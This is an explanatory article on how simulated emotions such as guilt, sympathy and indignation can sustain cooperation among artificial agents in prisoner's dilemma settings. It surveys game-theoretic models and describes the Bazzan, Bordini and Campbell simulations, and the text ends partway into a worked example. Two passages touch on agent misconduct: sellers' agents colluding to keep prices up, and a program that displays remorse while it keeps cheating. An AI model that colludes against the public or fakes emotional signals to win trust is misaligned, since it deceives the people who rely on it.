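# Moral sentiments and emotions as mechanisms for cooperation among artificial agents

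## The problem of cooperation and the idea of giving agents moral sentiments

Moral sentiments in artificial agents are simplified versions of emotions such as generosity, guilt, gratitude and indignation. Researchers write them into computer programs to test whether the programs cooperate when self-interest alone would lead them to exploit one another. In this field, an artificial agent is any program that chooses its own actions, from a few lines of code that play a simple game to a language model that negotiates a purchase. *Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise* (Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell, 1997) describes the best-known early example, a simulated society in which some agents are generous to members of their own group. Later researchers have tried related ideas in models of evolution, programs that learn by trial and error, experiments with human players,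 and language models.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, defines a social dilemma as a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each participant can gain at the others' expense by not cooperating. One of his examples is climate change, where each country's emissions make little difference, so each would rather let the others make the cuts.

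The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma for two players. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to cooperate or to defect. The name comes from a story about two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game itself to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. In the version that Bazzan and many others use, the players earn these points:

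| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 each |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is better in both cases, so the player does not need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. The same reasoning holds for the partner, and two players who both follow it get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

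The problem remains when the players move in turn. David Hume described it about two centuries before Flood and Dresher, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would benefit from the other's help. But the farmer who would have to help first expects nothing back, since "I shou'd in vain depend upon your gratitude", so they work alone and both lose their harvests. The problem would disappear if he could count on his neighbour's gratitude. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is worth little if the person who made it will have no incentive to keep it when the time comes.

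### Repetition and tit-for-tat

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next, so acting selfishly may no longer be to a player's advantage. But if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because a defection can't be punished afterwards. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Real people mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds. If there is instead a fixed chance of another round after each one, the players have no known last round from which to reason backwards.

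Tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy that takes advantage of this. A player using it cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did in the round before. Here are four rounds against an agent that always defects, a strategy often abbreviated to ALLD:

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | Points for tit-for-tat | Points for always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
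| 2 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **3** | **8** |

The defector wins this match, but only because of the 5 points it gets in the first round, which it will never get from this partner again. Over the same four rounds, two tit-for-tat players would have earned 12 points each, and two defectors 4 each.

Whether tit-for-tat does well overall therefore depends on who else is playing and for how long. When two tit-for-tat players and two defectors all play one another in four-round matches, each defector finishes with 20 points and each tit-for-tat player with 18. In ten-round matches, each tit-for-tat player finishes with 48 points and each defector with 38.

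The same arithmetic gives a threshold for the chance of another round. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player who defects once gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round, when it returns to cooperation and the partner retaliates. A single defection therefore raises the player's expected total only if the chance of a next round is below two thirds. Defecting in every round does so only if the chance is below one half. Above two thirds, a purely selfish player can do no better against tit-for-tat than to cooperate throughout.

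This cooperation requires no emotion, and any model of moral sentiments has to be compared with it. But it is not guaranteed. The best reply to a partner who always defects is still to defect, so a pair of players can remain stuck at 1 point each however long the game lasts. Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Baumann notes that more generous variants, which let some defections pass, can do better for this reason.

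Tit-for-tat became famous after Robert Axelrod invited game theorists in the early 1980s to submit programs for a tournament. It won, and it won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, answers a defection at once, resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does, and is easy for other players to understand. Later work suggests that it was also partly lucky in its opponents. In the closest re-run, about twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

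### Agents with separate goals

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* describes a multi-agent system as several autonomous entities with different information, diverging interests, or both. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* uses their example of a program that shops online for its owner. To shop well, the program needs information about its owner's tastes and budget, and about the other programs it will meet, such as rival bidders in an auction or agents acting for the shops.

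If one company owns all the agents in a warehouse, it can give them a common goal, which leaves only the problem of coordinating them. A customer's shopping agent and the shop's agent have no common goal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They point out that making each agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Two loyal agents can still defect on each other while each serves its owner as well as it can.

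This was mostly a question about simulations in the 1990s, but it is now a practical one. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes businesses using language-model agents to write software and deal directly with customers, and individuals using them for everyday tasks. Testing has lagged behind this use. *CoopEval* (2026) identifies only two benchmarks that concern multi-agent systems among the hundreds on public leaderboards in April 2026.

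Designers do not always want agents to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a separate failure, since sellers' agents can cooperate to keep prices up, which competition authorities want to stop. Where cooperation is welcome, designers can get it by changing the situation, for instance through enforceable contracts or a central authority that adds rewards and fines, or by changing the agents themselves. People seem to depend on both. According to social psychology research cited by Baumann, trust and other feelings guide human behaviour in social dilemmas alongside calculation. He adds that such emotions arguably evolved for that purpose.

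### What "emotion" means in these models

A moral sentiment is an emotion, such as generosity, guilt, gratitude or indignation, that moves an agent to act for or against others to its own disadvantage. Indignation, for example, can lead someone to punish a cheat when ignoring the cheat would serve them better. Bazzan and colleagues took the idea from Matt Ridley's book *The Origins of Virtue* (1996). They present Ridley as arguing that people without such feelings would be "rational fools", who grab what they can in the short term and then find that nobody will deal with them. In this account, feelings hold people back from such behavior and earn them a reputation that benefits them later.

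In this literature, "emotion" names a functional role. Part of a program plays the role of guilt, for example, if it responds to the kind of event that would make a person feel guilty and shifts the program's behaviour in the direction guilt would shift a person's. A line of code that subtracts points after the agent has exploited a partner can play that role, so researchers need not claim that the program feels anything. When Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell returned to their model in *Moral Sentiments in Multi-agent Systems* (1999), they put "moral sentiments" in quotation marks in their summary.

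The same caution appears in recent work on language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and caused by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that having functional emotions does not imply any subjective experience.

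Some psychologists think even this modest usage goes too far. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that an emotion need not involve consciousness or a body, but they require it to involve interpreting situations flexibly and to temporarily reorganise how the whole system works, as fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. In their view, the language model that Sofroniew's team studied does not clearly meet that standard, and a line of code that subtracts points plainly does not. The weaker sense is enough for asking whether a population of programs cooperates, but not for concluding that human guilt works in the same way. Papers that begin with human psychology and end with a simulation sometimes draw that conclusion anyway.

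### Three places where an emotion can enter an agent

The emotion can be a rule that tells the agent what to do in a given situation. A person with such a rule might always pay for a friend who is short of money, without asking whether the friend will return the favour. In the simulation by Bazzan and colleagues, a generous agent cooperates with members of its own group unless it is poor and its partner is wealthy. The agent chooses by checking its own state and its partner's, without comparing payoffs.

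An emotion can change what an agent values. The agent still chooses the option it values most, but the emotion changes how much it values each one. A customer who receives ten pounds too much in change may hand it back because the guilt of keeping it would outweigh the money. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies pairs of programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and learn from rewards designed to reflect different moral theories.

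Guilt differs from a fixed rule because a large enough payoff can outweigh it. Suppose guilt takes 3 points off the value of exploiting a cooperative partner. Exploitation still earns the agent a material payoff of 5 points in the game, but its subjective utility, the value after subtracting guilt, is only 2. Cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate. If the material payoff for exploitation rises from 5 to 7, its subjective utility rises to 4 and the agent defects, while an agent with a fixed rule would behave as before.

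Expressing an emotion can also affect cooperation by changing how others respond. If a driver cuts in and then raises a hand in apology, the driver behind may be less inclined to retaliate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) cites earlier findings that facial displays of emotion can promote or hinder cooperation, depending on the context, and then tests whether emotional expressions affect cooperation in generative AI models. An agent can display an emotion without having it. The apologetic driver may not be sorry, and a program that shows a sad face may contain nothing more than an instruction to show one.

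A single model can use more than one of these. For instance, a robot might lose points for cheating and also look ashamed. If cooperation increases, the experimenter has to work out which of the two caused it.

### Explained or built in?

A model of this kind may explain cooperation, or its designers may have built cooperation in and called it an emotion. Bazzan and colleagues aimed "to demonstrate Ridley's point" that agents with moral sentiments benefit their whole group. But if a programmer instructs agents to cooperate with their own group, their cooperation is not a discovery, and the payoff table already implies that a group whose members cooperate will earn more than a group whose members defect. The word "generosity" also has no effect on the simulation, since every result would be the same if it were replaced with "rule 7".

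Such a model can still show consequences that the programmer did not write down. The rule for generous agents does not specify how many points they will lose to selfish members of their own group, or whether they would have done just as well with plain tit-for-tat, so one has to run the simulation to find out.

When the emotion changes what an agent values, the agent works out its own move, which leaves more room for a surprising result. But the result then depends on the size of the emotion. A guilt penalty of 3 points was enough to make the agent above cooperate with a cooperative partner. With a penalty of 1 it would have defected, because defecting would still have been worth 4 points, compared with 3 for cooperating. A researcher who picks the penalty by hand has therefore more or less picked the result. It would be more convincing if the penalty came from natural selection in a simulated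 population or from a learning process.

Experiments in which agents display emotion to human partners avoid part of this problem, because the researcher did not program the humans' responses. But these experiments measure how people react to signs of emotion, so they leave open whether an agent's own guilt or gratitude, if it had any, would make that agent more cooperative.

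## Theory: how a feeling can change a game

Long before anyone tried the idea on artificial agents, philosophers, biologists and economists argued that feelings help people cooperate. They disagree about how. Some say feelings repair long relationships after one side has cheated, while others say they make a person trustworthy in a one-time deal. The difference matters when building artificial agents because a sentiment that supports cooperation under some conditions can leave an agent open to exploitation under others.

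### Sympathy and the impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith used "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling with any emotion, and he thought it worked through the imagination. We can't feel another person's pain directly, so we picture ourselves in their situation and feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. The sufferer wants this fellow-feeling but knows that onlookers feel less than he does, so he tones his emotion down to a level they can share, while they try to feel more. In a passage that Clark (2010) quotes, Smith says that "to restrain our selfish, and to indulge our benevolent affections" is the perfection of human nature.

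After years of judging others and being judged, a person learns to look at his own conduct as a fair and well-informed stranger would. Smith called this imagined stranger the impartial spectator. Someone who has secretly cheated a partner can still see that the spectator would side with the partner, and he feels remorse. *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001) summarises a similar point about social norms by the social theorist Jon Elster. Breaking a norm can cause shame or guilt even if nobody sees it, and a punishment that causes no material loss can still hurt because the offender recognises the contempt behind it.

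Economists usually simplify Smith's account by adding part of the partner's payoff to the agent's own utility and calling the result sympathy or empathy. The effects of this version are easy to calculate, but it leaves out most of what Smith described. Michel (2022), in *De l'homo oeconomicus empathique à l'homo sympathicus*, objects that it makes sympathy a trait of one person, when for Smith it was a process between people who want their feelings to agree. She considers a 2001 model by the economist David Sally closer to Smith's account. In Sally's model, sympathy fades with physical and psychological distance and depends on how much sympathy the other player returns. Players who are close enough can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

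### Feelings that keep an exchange going

The biologist Robert Trivers asked in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) how natural selection could favour helping someone who is not a relative. He imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a one in twenty risk of drowning with him. If the two later swap roles, each has exchanged a one in two chance of death for about one in ten. Both gain, but a man who accepts a rescue and never attempts one gains more.

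Trivers argued that several human emotions evolved to deal with this temptation. Gratitude leads people to repay favours, and to repay more when the helper gave up more. Anger at cheats, which he called moralistic aggression, stops a generous person from continuing to help someone who gives nothing back. Guilt leads the cheat to make amends, so the exchange can continue.

Guilt can stop the alternating retaliation that an accidental defection sets off between two tit-for-tat players. Suppose the player who defected by accident feels guilty and keeps cooperating when its partner retaliates. With the standard payoffs, it gets 5 points in the round of the mistake and 0 in the next, while its partner gets 0 and then 5. Both then return to 3 points per round. Compared with unbroken cooperation, each player loses one point in total, however long the game lasts.

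A calculating player could make the same apology without feeling anything, so this does not prove that guilt is necessary. Trivers was explaining where the emotions came from, and he described such evolutionary models as designed to "take the altruism out of altruism". He also saw that once displays of guilt and gratitude influence other people, selection will favour those who can fake them, a problem later writers have spent much effort on.

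### How guilt changes the payoffs

Guilt can also change a single round. Suppose that an agent loses g points of subjective utility whenever it defects on a partner who cooperated, and feels nothing when it defects on a defector. If both players are like this, they face the following table:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the player, 5 − g for the partner |
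| **Player defects** | 5 − g for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 each |

Against a cooperator, cooperation is worth 3 and defection 5 − g, so cooperation is the best reply once g is above 2. Against a defector, defection is still the best reply, since it brings 1 and cooperation brings 0. Each player now does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

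A guilty player therefore still needs some confidence in its partner. If it expects cooperation with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth (5 − g)p + (1 − p). Cooperation is better when p is above 1/(g − 1), which means above 1/2 with guilt of 3 points and above 1/4 with guilt of 5 points. No amount of guilt makes the player cooperate with a partner who is certain to defect.

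That protection depends on what triggers the guilt. If an agent felt guilty after every defection, including defection on a defector, any g above 2 would make it cooperate with everyone, and a selfish partner could exploit it for 5 points every round. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) uses a narrower trigger. Some players are honest and always cooperate, while others are strategic and choose. A strategic player bears a moral cost only for defecting on an honest partner, and still gains by defecting on a strategic partner who cooperates. Its choice therefore depends on what kind of partner it thinks it has and what it expects that partner to do.

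The size of the stakes also affects whether a player cheats. In *When is Trust Robust?* (2024), one player proposes a joint project of size x and the other can cheat. If the second player is honest, each gets x. If the second player cheats, they get 2x minus a personal cost and the proposer gets nothing. When that cost is a fixed amount k, the second player gains more by cheating whenever x is larger than k. The model also includes "scoundrels", who always cheat and whom the proposer cannot tell from the rest.

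### How sympathy changes the payoffs

Now suppose that the agent feels no guilt but adds a share a of its partner's points to its own. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 + a |

Against a defector, cooperation is better when 5a exceeds 1 + a, so a must be above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3a exceeds 5, so a must be above 2/3. The threshold is lower against a defector because defecting there gains the player only 1 point while the partner loses 4. Against a cooperator, defecting gains the player 2 points and the partner loses 3. The agent considers only points, so it ignores whether its partner behaved badly.

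When a is below 1/4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and when a is above 2/3, a player cooperates whatever its partner does. Between these values, each player prefers to do the opposite of the other, which makes the game Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If a is 1/2, for example, a player would rather defect against a cooperator (worth 5 to it) than cooperate with one (4.5), but would rather cooperate with a defector (2.5) than defect against one (1.5).

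Two such players do not settle on mutual cooperation, because either of them would then prefer to defect. If they have no way of agreeing who will give way, then in the symmetric equilibrium each cooperates at random with probability (4a − 1)/(1 + a). At a = 1/2 that is two times in three, and each player earns about 2.56 material points a round. This is much better than the 1 point each would earn from mutual defection, but in many rounds one player exploits the other. When sympathetic agents play repeatedly, one can also end up always cooperating while the other always defects.

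An agent can be moral without caring about its partner's points. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) discusses "Kantian" agents, which value each move by what they would receive if everyone made it. In the standard game, such an agent values cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, so it cooperates with anyone. Critics complain that it behaves as if its choice could determine its partner's. Istrate notes that the economist Robert Frank calls this "voodoo causation".

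### Fairness and disappointed expectations

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave economics its standard formula for a dislike of unequal outcomes in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two players, with x for the agent's own material payoff and y for its partner's, it is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much the agent minds having less than its partner, and β how much it minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and that α is at least as large as β, which means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

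In the prisoner's dilemma the two equal outcomes keep their values of 3 and 1. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, and being exploited is worth −5α. An agent therefore cooperates with a cooperator if β is above 2/5, and never with a defector. This is again an assurance game, with 5β in place of guilt, but an agent that dislikes being behind needs to be more confident that the other will cooperate. A β of 0.6 reduces the value of exploiting a cooperator by 3 points, as guilt did in the example above. There, the agent needed a better than even chance that the other would cooperate. If α is also 0.6, it needs a chance of more than 80 per cent.

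To apply the formula, an agent needs to know both players' material payoffs but not their intentions. However, an observer who sees the agent cooperate can't conclude that it dislikes inequality. In a prisoner's dilemma with symmetric payoffs, a dislike of inequality, a wish to raise the total payoff and a concern for whoever has least all predict the same choices (Shields, 2022).

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg start from expectations in *Guilt in Games* (2007). In their model, people feel guilty about leaving someone with less than that person expected. If E is the payoff the partner expected, the simplest form is:

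U = x − θ · max(E − y, 0)

Here θ measures how prone the agent is to guilt. The full definition also excludes any disappointment that the agent could not have prevented. Suppose that the partner cooperates and believes the agent will cooperate with probability q, and so expects 3q points. If the agent defects, the partner gets 0, and the agent values the outcome at 5 − 3θq. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate when θq is above 2/3. If the partner expects nothing, the agent has no reason to feel guilty about defecting, so a partner's fear of betrayal can be self-fulfilling.

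Taken literally, the formula also makes an agent feel guilty about disappointing a defector. A defecting partner who believes with probability q that the agent will cooperate expects 1 + 4q points, but gets only 1 if the agent defects too. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate and be exploited when θq is above 1/4. The two thresholds, 1/4 and 2/3, are the same as those for sympathy, with θq in place of a. Both models are called guilt, but this one can turn the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, while a fixed penalty for exploiting cooperators turns it into an assurance game.

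The agent in this model also needs more information than the others. It must know its partner's payoffs and estimate what the partner expected, which means forming a belief about another agent's belief. An agent with a fixed guilt penalty only needs to see the two moves.

With so many possible terms to add, a theorist can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Frank has proposed a restriction he calls the adaptive standard of rationality. In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), he explains that an economist may add a taste to the model only after showing plausibly that people who have it can still compete for resources. Guilt seems unlikely to meet this standard, because it makes people turn down points.

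### Why it can pay to have a conscience

Frank's own answer begins with the commitment problem. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988) he imagines two people who could run a successful restaurant together, one as cook and the other as manager. The cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither would be caught. If both are purely selfish and know it, they never open the restaurant, but if each knows the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they open it and do well. Their capacity for guilt benefits them before either has a chance to cheat, because it makes them acceptable as partners. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is an advantage where trust matters.

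Guilt works by changing the choice of the player who feels it, but anger solves a different commitment problem by changing someone else's choice. Suppose that after a round of the prisoner's dilemma an exploited player can give up 1 point to take 3 away from the exploiter. A selfish victim won't do it, since its score would fall from 0 to −1 for no gain, so its threat to retaliate is empty. If outrage makes revenge worth more than 1 point to the victim, it will retaliate, leaving the exploiter with 2 points when it could have had 3 by cooperating. A selfish partner who knows this cooperates, so the angry player never has to retaliate.

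*Explaining Tastes*, a teaching guide to a chapter of Frank's economics textbook, applies the same reasoning to petty theft. Prosecuting someone over a small sum is rarely worthwhile, but a thief who expects a victim to prosecute anyway has reason to leave that victim alone. The guide also notes that a national leader known to be vengeful may deter attacks, but may also cause great harm by retaliating after an accident.

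Matt Ridley's *The Origins of Virtue* brought this argument to a wider public. The phrase "rational fools", which Ridley uses, comes from a 1977 essay by the economist Amartya Sen. Bazzan and colleagues summarise Ridley as saying that moral sentiments guarantee our commitments and so make complicated social relations possible. In this account, people also do things that never benefit them, such as tipping in a restaurant they will not visit again, because they are driven by sentiments that originally served to win the trust of others. *Virtue is a grace*, an essay in the magazine Prospect, describes the distinction between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward as the key to Frank's theory.

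Part of this argument shows only that being short-sighted is foolish. If selfish people do badly because others remember what they did, a patient selfish person will behave well to protect his reputation, just as a selfish player cooperates with tit-for-tat when another round is likely enough. Frank's theory also covers repeated dealings, because he argues that people give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Guilt is unpleasant now, so it can outweigh a present temptation when a distant loss of reputation would not. But his theory goes furthest beyond reciprocity in encounters that happen only once.

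### The cost of recognising an honest partner

In a single encounter, honesty that nobody can see puts a player at a disadvantage. Suppose that a share r of a population is honest and always cooperates, the rest are dishonest and always defect, and all of them meet at random. With the standard payoffs, honest players average 3r and dishonest players average 1 + 4r. Dishonest players do better at every value of r, and if the more successful type multiplies, honesty disappears.

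The result changes if honest people can recognise one another and choose their partners. Staller and Petta report that Frank suggests two ways to recognise honest people, by reputation and by physical and behavioural clues such as facial expression, voice and posture. Using either to judge a stranger takes time and effort. *Explaining Tastes* gives an example in which two cooperators get 6 points each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator can spend 1 point on goggles that show whether someone is a cooperator or a defector.

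Cooperators who buy the goggles deal only with one another and earn 6 − 1 = 5, which leaves defectors to deal with each other and earn 4. Cooperators who don't buy the goggles meet partners at random and earn 6r on average, where r is now the share of cooperators. This is more than 5 only if r is above 5/6. Below that share, all cooperators buy the goggles, earn more than defectors and become more common. Above it, they stop buying them. Defectors then meet partners at random too and earn 4 + 4r on average, which is more than 6r, so their share grows again.

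The population therefore settles at five cooperators to every defector. At that ratio, a cooperator earns 5 whether it checks or not, while a defector earns 4 if all the cooperators check and about 7.3 if none do. Some defectors survive because, when they are this rare, cooperators gain nothing by checking for them.

The outcome depends heavily on the payoffs and the cost of checking. If two defectors got 5.5 each instead of 4, they would always do better than cooperators, who would die out. Raising the cost of checking also reduces the share of cooperators. At a cost of c points, the stable share is 1 − c/6, but only while c is below 2. Above that, a careful cooperator earns less than a defector among defectors. With the report's standard payoffs instead, a cost of 1 gives a stable share of two thirds. If checking were free, the defectors would disappear. *The Evolution of Defectors and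 Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's theory for students, illustrates this case with defectors who are all born with a letter D on the forehead.

In *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt (2004) reach a similar conclusion about dealings between strangers. They use what they call an indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine what people do and material success determines which preferences spread. They find that trustworthiness must be detectable to survive in large groups, which leaves room for an organisation that tracks people's conduct for a fee. They compare their theoretical design with institutions that have emerged online, such as eBay. Such an arrangement needs records of past behaviour but does not need facial expressions.

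Being recognised can help even someone who can't choose partners. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* develops Frank's theory into an account of honesty, responsibility, anger and vengefulness, and argues that commitment requires neither repeated meetings nor a special population structure. The angry player above, for example, benefits as soon as its present partner knows about its temper.

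### Could a cheat fake the signs?

If honest people get better partners because they look honest, a cheat who looked honest would do better still. With the standard payoffs, a perfect mimic among honest players gets 5 points from each partner, while honest players get 3 from one another. Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after a gene imagined by Richard Dawkins that gives its bearers green beards and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. The arrangement works until a mutant appears with the beard but not the kindness. The biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West have argued that Frank's 1987 model is open to this objection. It includes honest people who tend to look honest and dishonest people who tend to look dishonest, but no separate type that looks honest and acts dishonestly, which would take over if it were added.

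Frank replies that the signs of emotion are hard to produce on purpose. Most people can't blush or move certain facial muscles at will. He thinks that the feelings came first, as a way to control impulses, and that onlookers only later learned to read the bodily changes that went with them. If one mechanism produces both the guilt and the blush, then a mutation that removes the guilt should also remove the blush. A cheat would need a second mechanism to imitate the blush, and might do it badly.

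This meets the objection only if the link between sign and feeling is hard to break, which the argument can't establish by itself. Natural selection might gradually separate the two, and some people are already good actors. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between scrutiny and deception. Frank argued that investment in scrutiny should grow with the damage cheats do, but by the same reasoning investment in deception should grow with what cheats can gain. The race may end in a stalemate, or one side may get ahead. Frank's argument allows for imperfect detection, since his population contains cheats anyway, but it requires honest people to earn as much as cheats on average. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), dispute that they do, based on experiments in which people predicted their partners' choices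 better than chance but selfish players still earned more.

A sign can also be reliable because sending it requires a sacrifice. In the model of *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling*, altruists who are good at inferring others' mental states gain a greater advantage when they can also signal their altruism, even though they lose something by signalling. Once these altruists are established, selfish mutants with the same ability to infer mental states do not displace them.

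Frank's defence does not carry over easily to artificial agents. It assumes that one bodily mechanism drives both conduct and expression, but a programmer can write the two separately. A program that displays remorse and keeps cheating is no harder to build than one that displays remorse and stops. For artificial agents, a record of past behaviour, or code that a partner can inspect, would have to replace blushing as evidence of trustworthiness.

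### Altruism that nobody has to recognise

Some theories avoid the problem of mimics by giving altruists a different advantage. Sonderegger (2013) starts from the tendency to assume that other people resemble oneself. Trustworthy people are therefore more optimistic about others and more willing to trade, while opportunists expect to be cheated and avoid trading. The extra trade can make up for what trustworthy people lose by not cheating, so both types may survive even though nobody can tell them apart. This can only work where there is enough honest trade to make optimism profitable.

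Herbert Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) explains altruism through what he called docility, a readiness to learn from other people and accept their advice, rather than through trade or emotion. Docile people benefit greatly, since nobody can work out alone which plants are poisonous or how to build a house. But they have too little time and knowledge to test everything they are taught. A society can therefore include some lessons that benefit the group but harm the learner, such as a duty to fight in its defence, and docile people will accept these along with the rest.

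Let d be the reproductive success that a person gains from docility, and c the amount lost through the altruistic behaviour that comes with it. A docile altruist does better than a selfish person who learns nothing from others whenever d is greater than c, since both benefit equally from other people's altruism. If d is 3 units and c is 1, the altruist is 2 units ahead. In effect, society takes part of what people gain from docility, but they are still better off than if they gave up what they learn.

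Bazzan and colleagues cite Simon for ideas similar to Ridley's, but the mechanisms differ. Simon's altruist benefits from being taught, rather than from being trusted as Ridley's does. People who fake remorse are therefore not a problem for Simon's theory, but it is vulnerable to someone who can learn the useful lessons and leave out those that help only the group, since that person would get the full 3 units and give up nothing. Simon answers that people are not clever enough to do this reliably. The two kinds of lesson arrive together, and a person who checked each one would lose most of the benefit of being taught.

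## The Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell simulations

Ana Bazzan, then at the University of Massachusetts, and Rafael Bordini and John Campbell of University College London presented their model at a symposium on socially intelligent agents in November 1997. Computer scientists already used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how programs come to cooperate, but few had given the players emotions or social ties. Bazzan and colleagues thought game theory might be partly responsible for this, because it tends to treat each agent as choosing alone and only from its own point of view. They built a small society in which some agents care about their own group, to see whether such agents make the whole group better off, as Ridley had argued about people.

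### Groups, fees and bankruptcy

Every agent belongs to a group. Membership represents an emotional tie, such as kinship or friendship, and the group is supposed to support members who are doing badly. The program draws pairs at random from the whole society, so an agent may play a fellow member in one step and a stranger in the next. In a society of three groups of four, only three of an agent's eleven possible partners are from its own group.

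Each agent pays one point to play, which represents the effort of dealing with others. The game itself has the standard payoffs, so after the fee the players are left with these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 each | −1 for the player, 4 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 4 for the player, −1 for the partner | 0 each |

The fee lowers every outcome by the same amount, so defection is still the better move in a single game. But two agents that both defect now gain nothing, and an agent that cooperates with a defector ends the game with less than it started with.

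An agent that runs too low on points is bankrupt and has to sit out. While it waits, it receives one point, which covers the fee for the next step. Bankruptcy is therefore never permanent, but it can recur. If a bankrupt altruist spends its point on a game with an egoist it has not met before, the altruist cooperates, gets nothing back and is bankrupt again.

The program also classifies agents as wealthy, medium or poor, according to their average points per step so far. Because this is an average, a single game affects it less as the simulation goes on. The 1997 paper says that "certain thresholds" separate the three states but does not give their values, so anyone rebuilding the model has to choose their own.

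### How the agents choose

Egoists defect in every game, even against members of their own group. Bazzan and colleagues call this behaviour rational, in the short-sighted sense of Ridley's "rational fools".

Altruists play tit-for-tat with outsiders, which the paper describes as playing a fair game. Within their own group they follow a different rule, which the paper calls playing with moral sentiments:

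| | Partner is poor | Partner is medium | Partner is wealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist is poor** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **Altruist is medium** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Altruist is wealthy** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

The single exception lets wealthy members help poor ones. When a poor altruist meets a wealthy altruist from its group, the poor one defects and the wealthy one cooperates, even though the wealthy one knows its partner will defect. After the fee, the poor agent gains 4 points and the wealthy one loses 1. A poor altruist does not take points this way from a partner in the poor or medium state. The exception fits a remark in the paper's summary of Ridley that moral sentiments make us want members of our own group to be somewhat self-interested, because that is better for the group too.

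To apply this rule, an altruist has to know its partner's group and how wealthy both of them are. The rule does not depend on how the partner has behaved before. An altruist therefore treats an egoist from its own group like any other member, and keeps cooperating however often the egoist defects. It stops only if it has become poor and the egoist is wealthy.

Bazzan and colleagues give two examples of moral sentiments, generosity and guilt about not having played fair, but only generosity has a counterpart in the simulations' rules. A poor altruist that takes 4 points from a wealthy partner does not try to make amends, and nothing in its later behaviour depends on having taken them.

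The six games below illustrate the rules. The altruist belongs to a mixed group and stays in the medium state throughout. The example assumes that the altruist remembers each outsider's last move separately.

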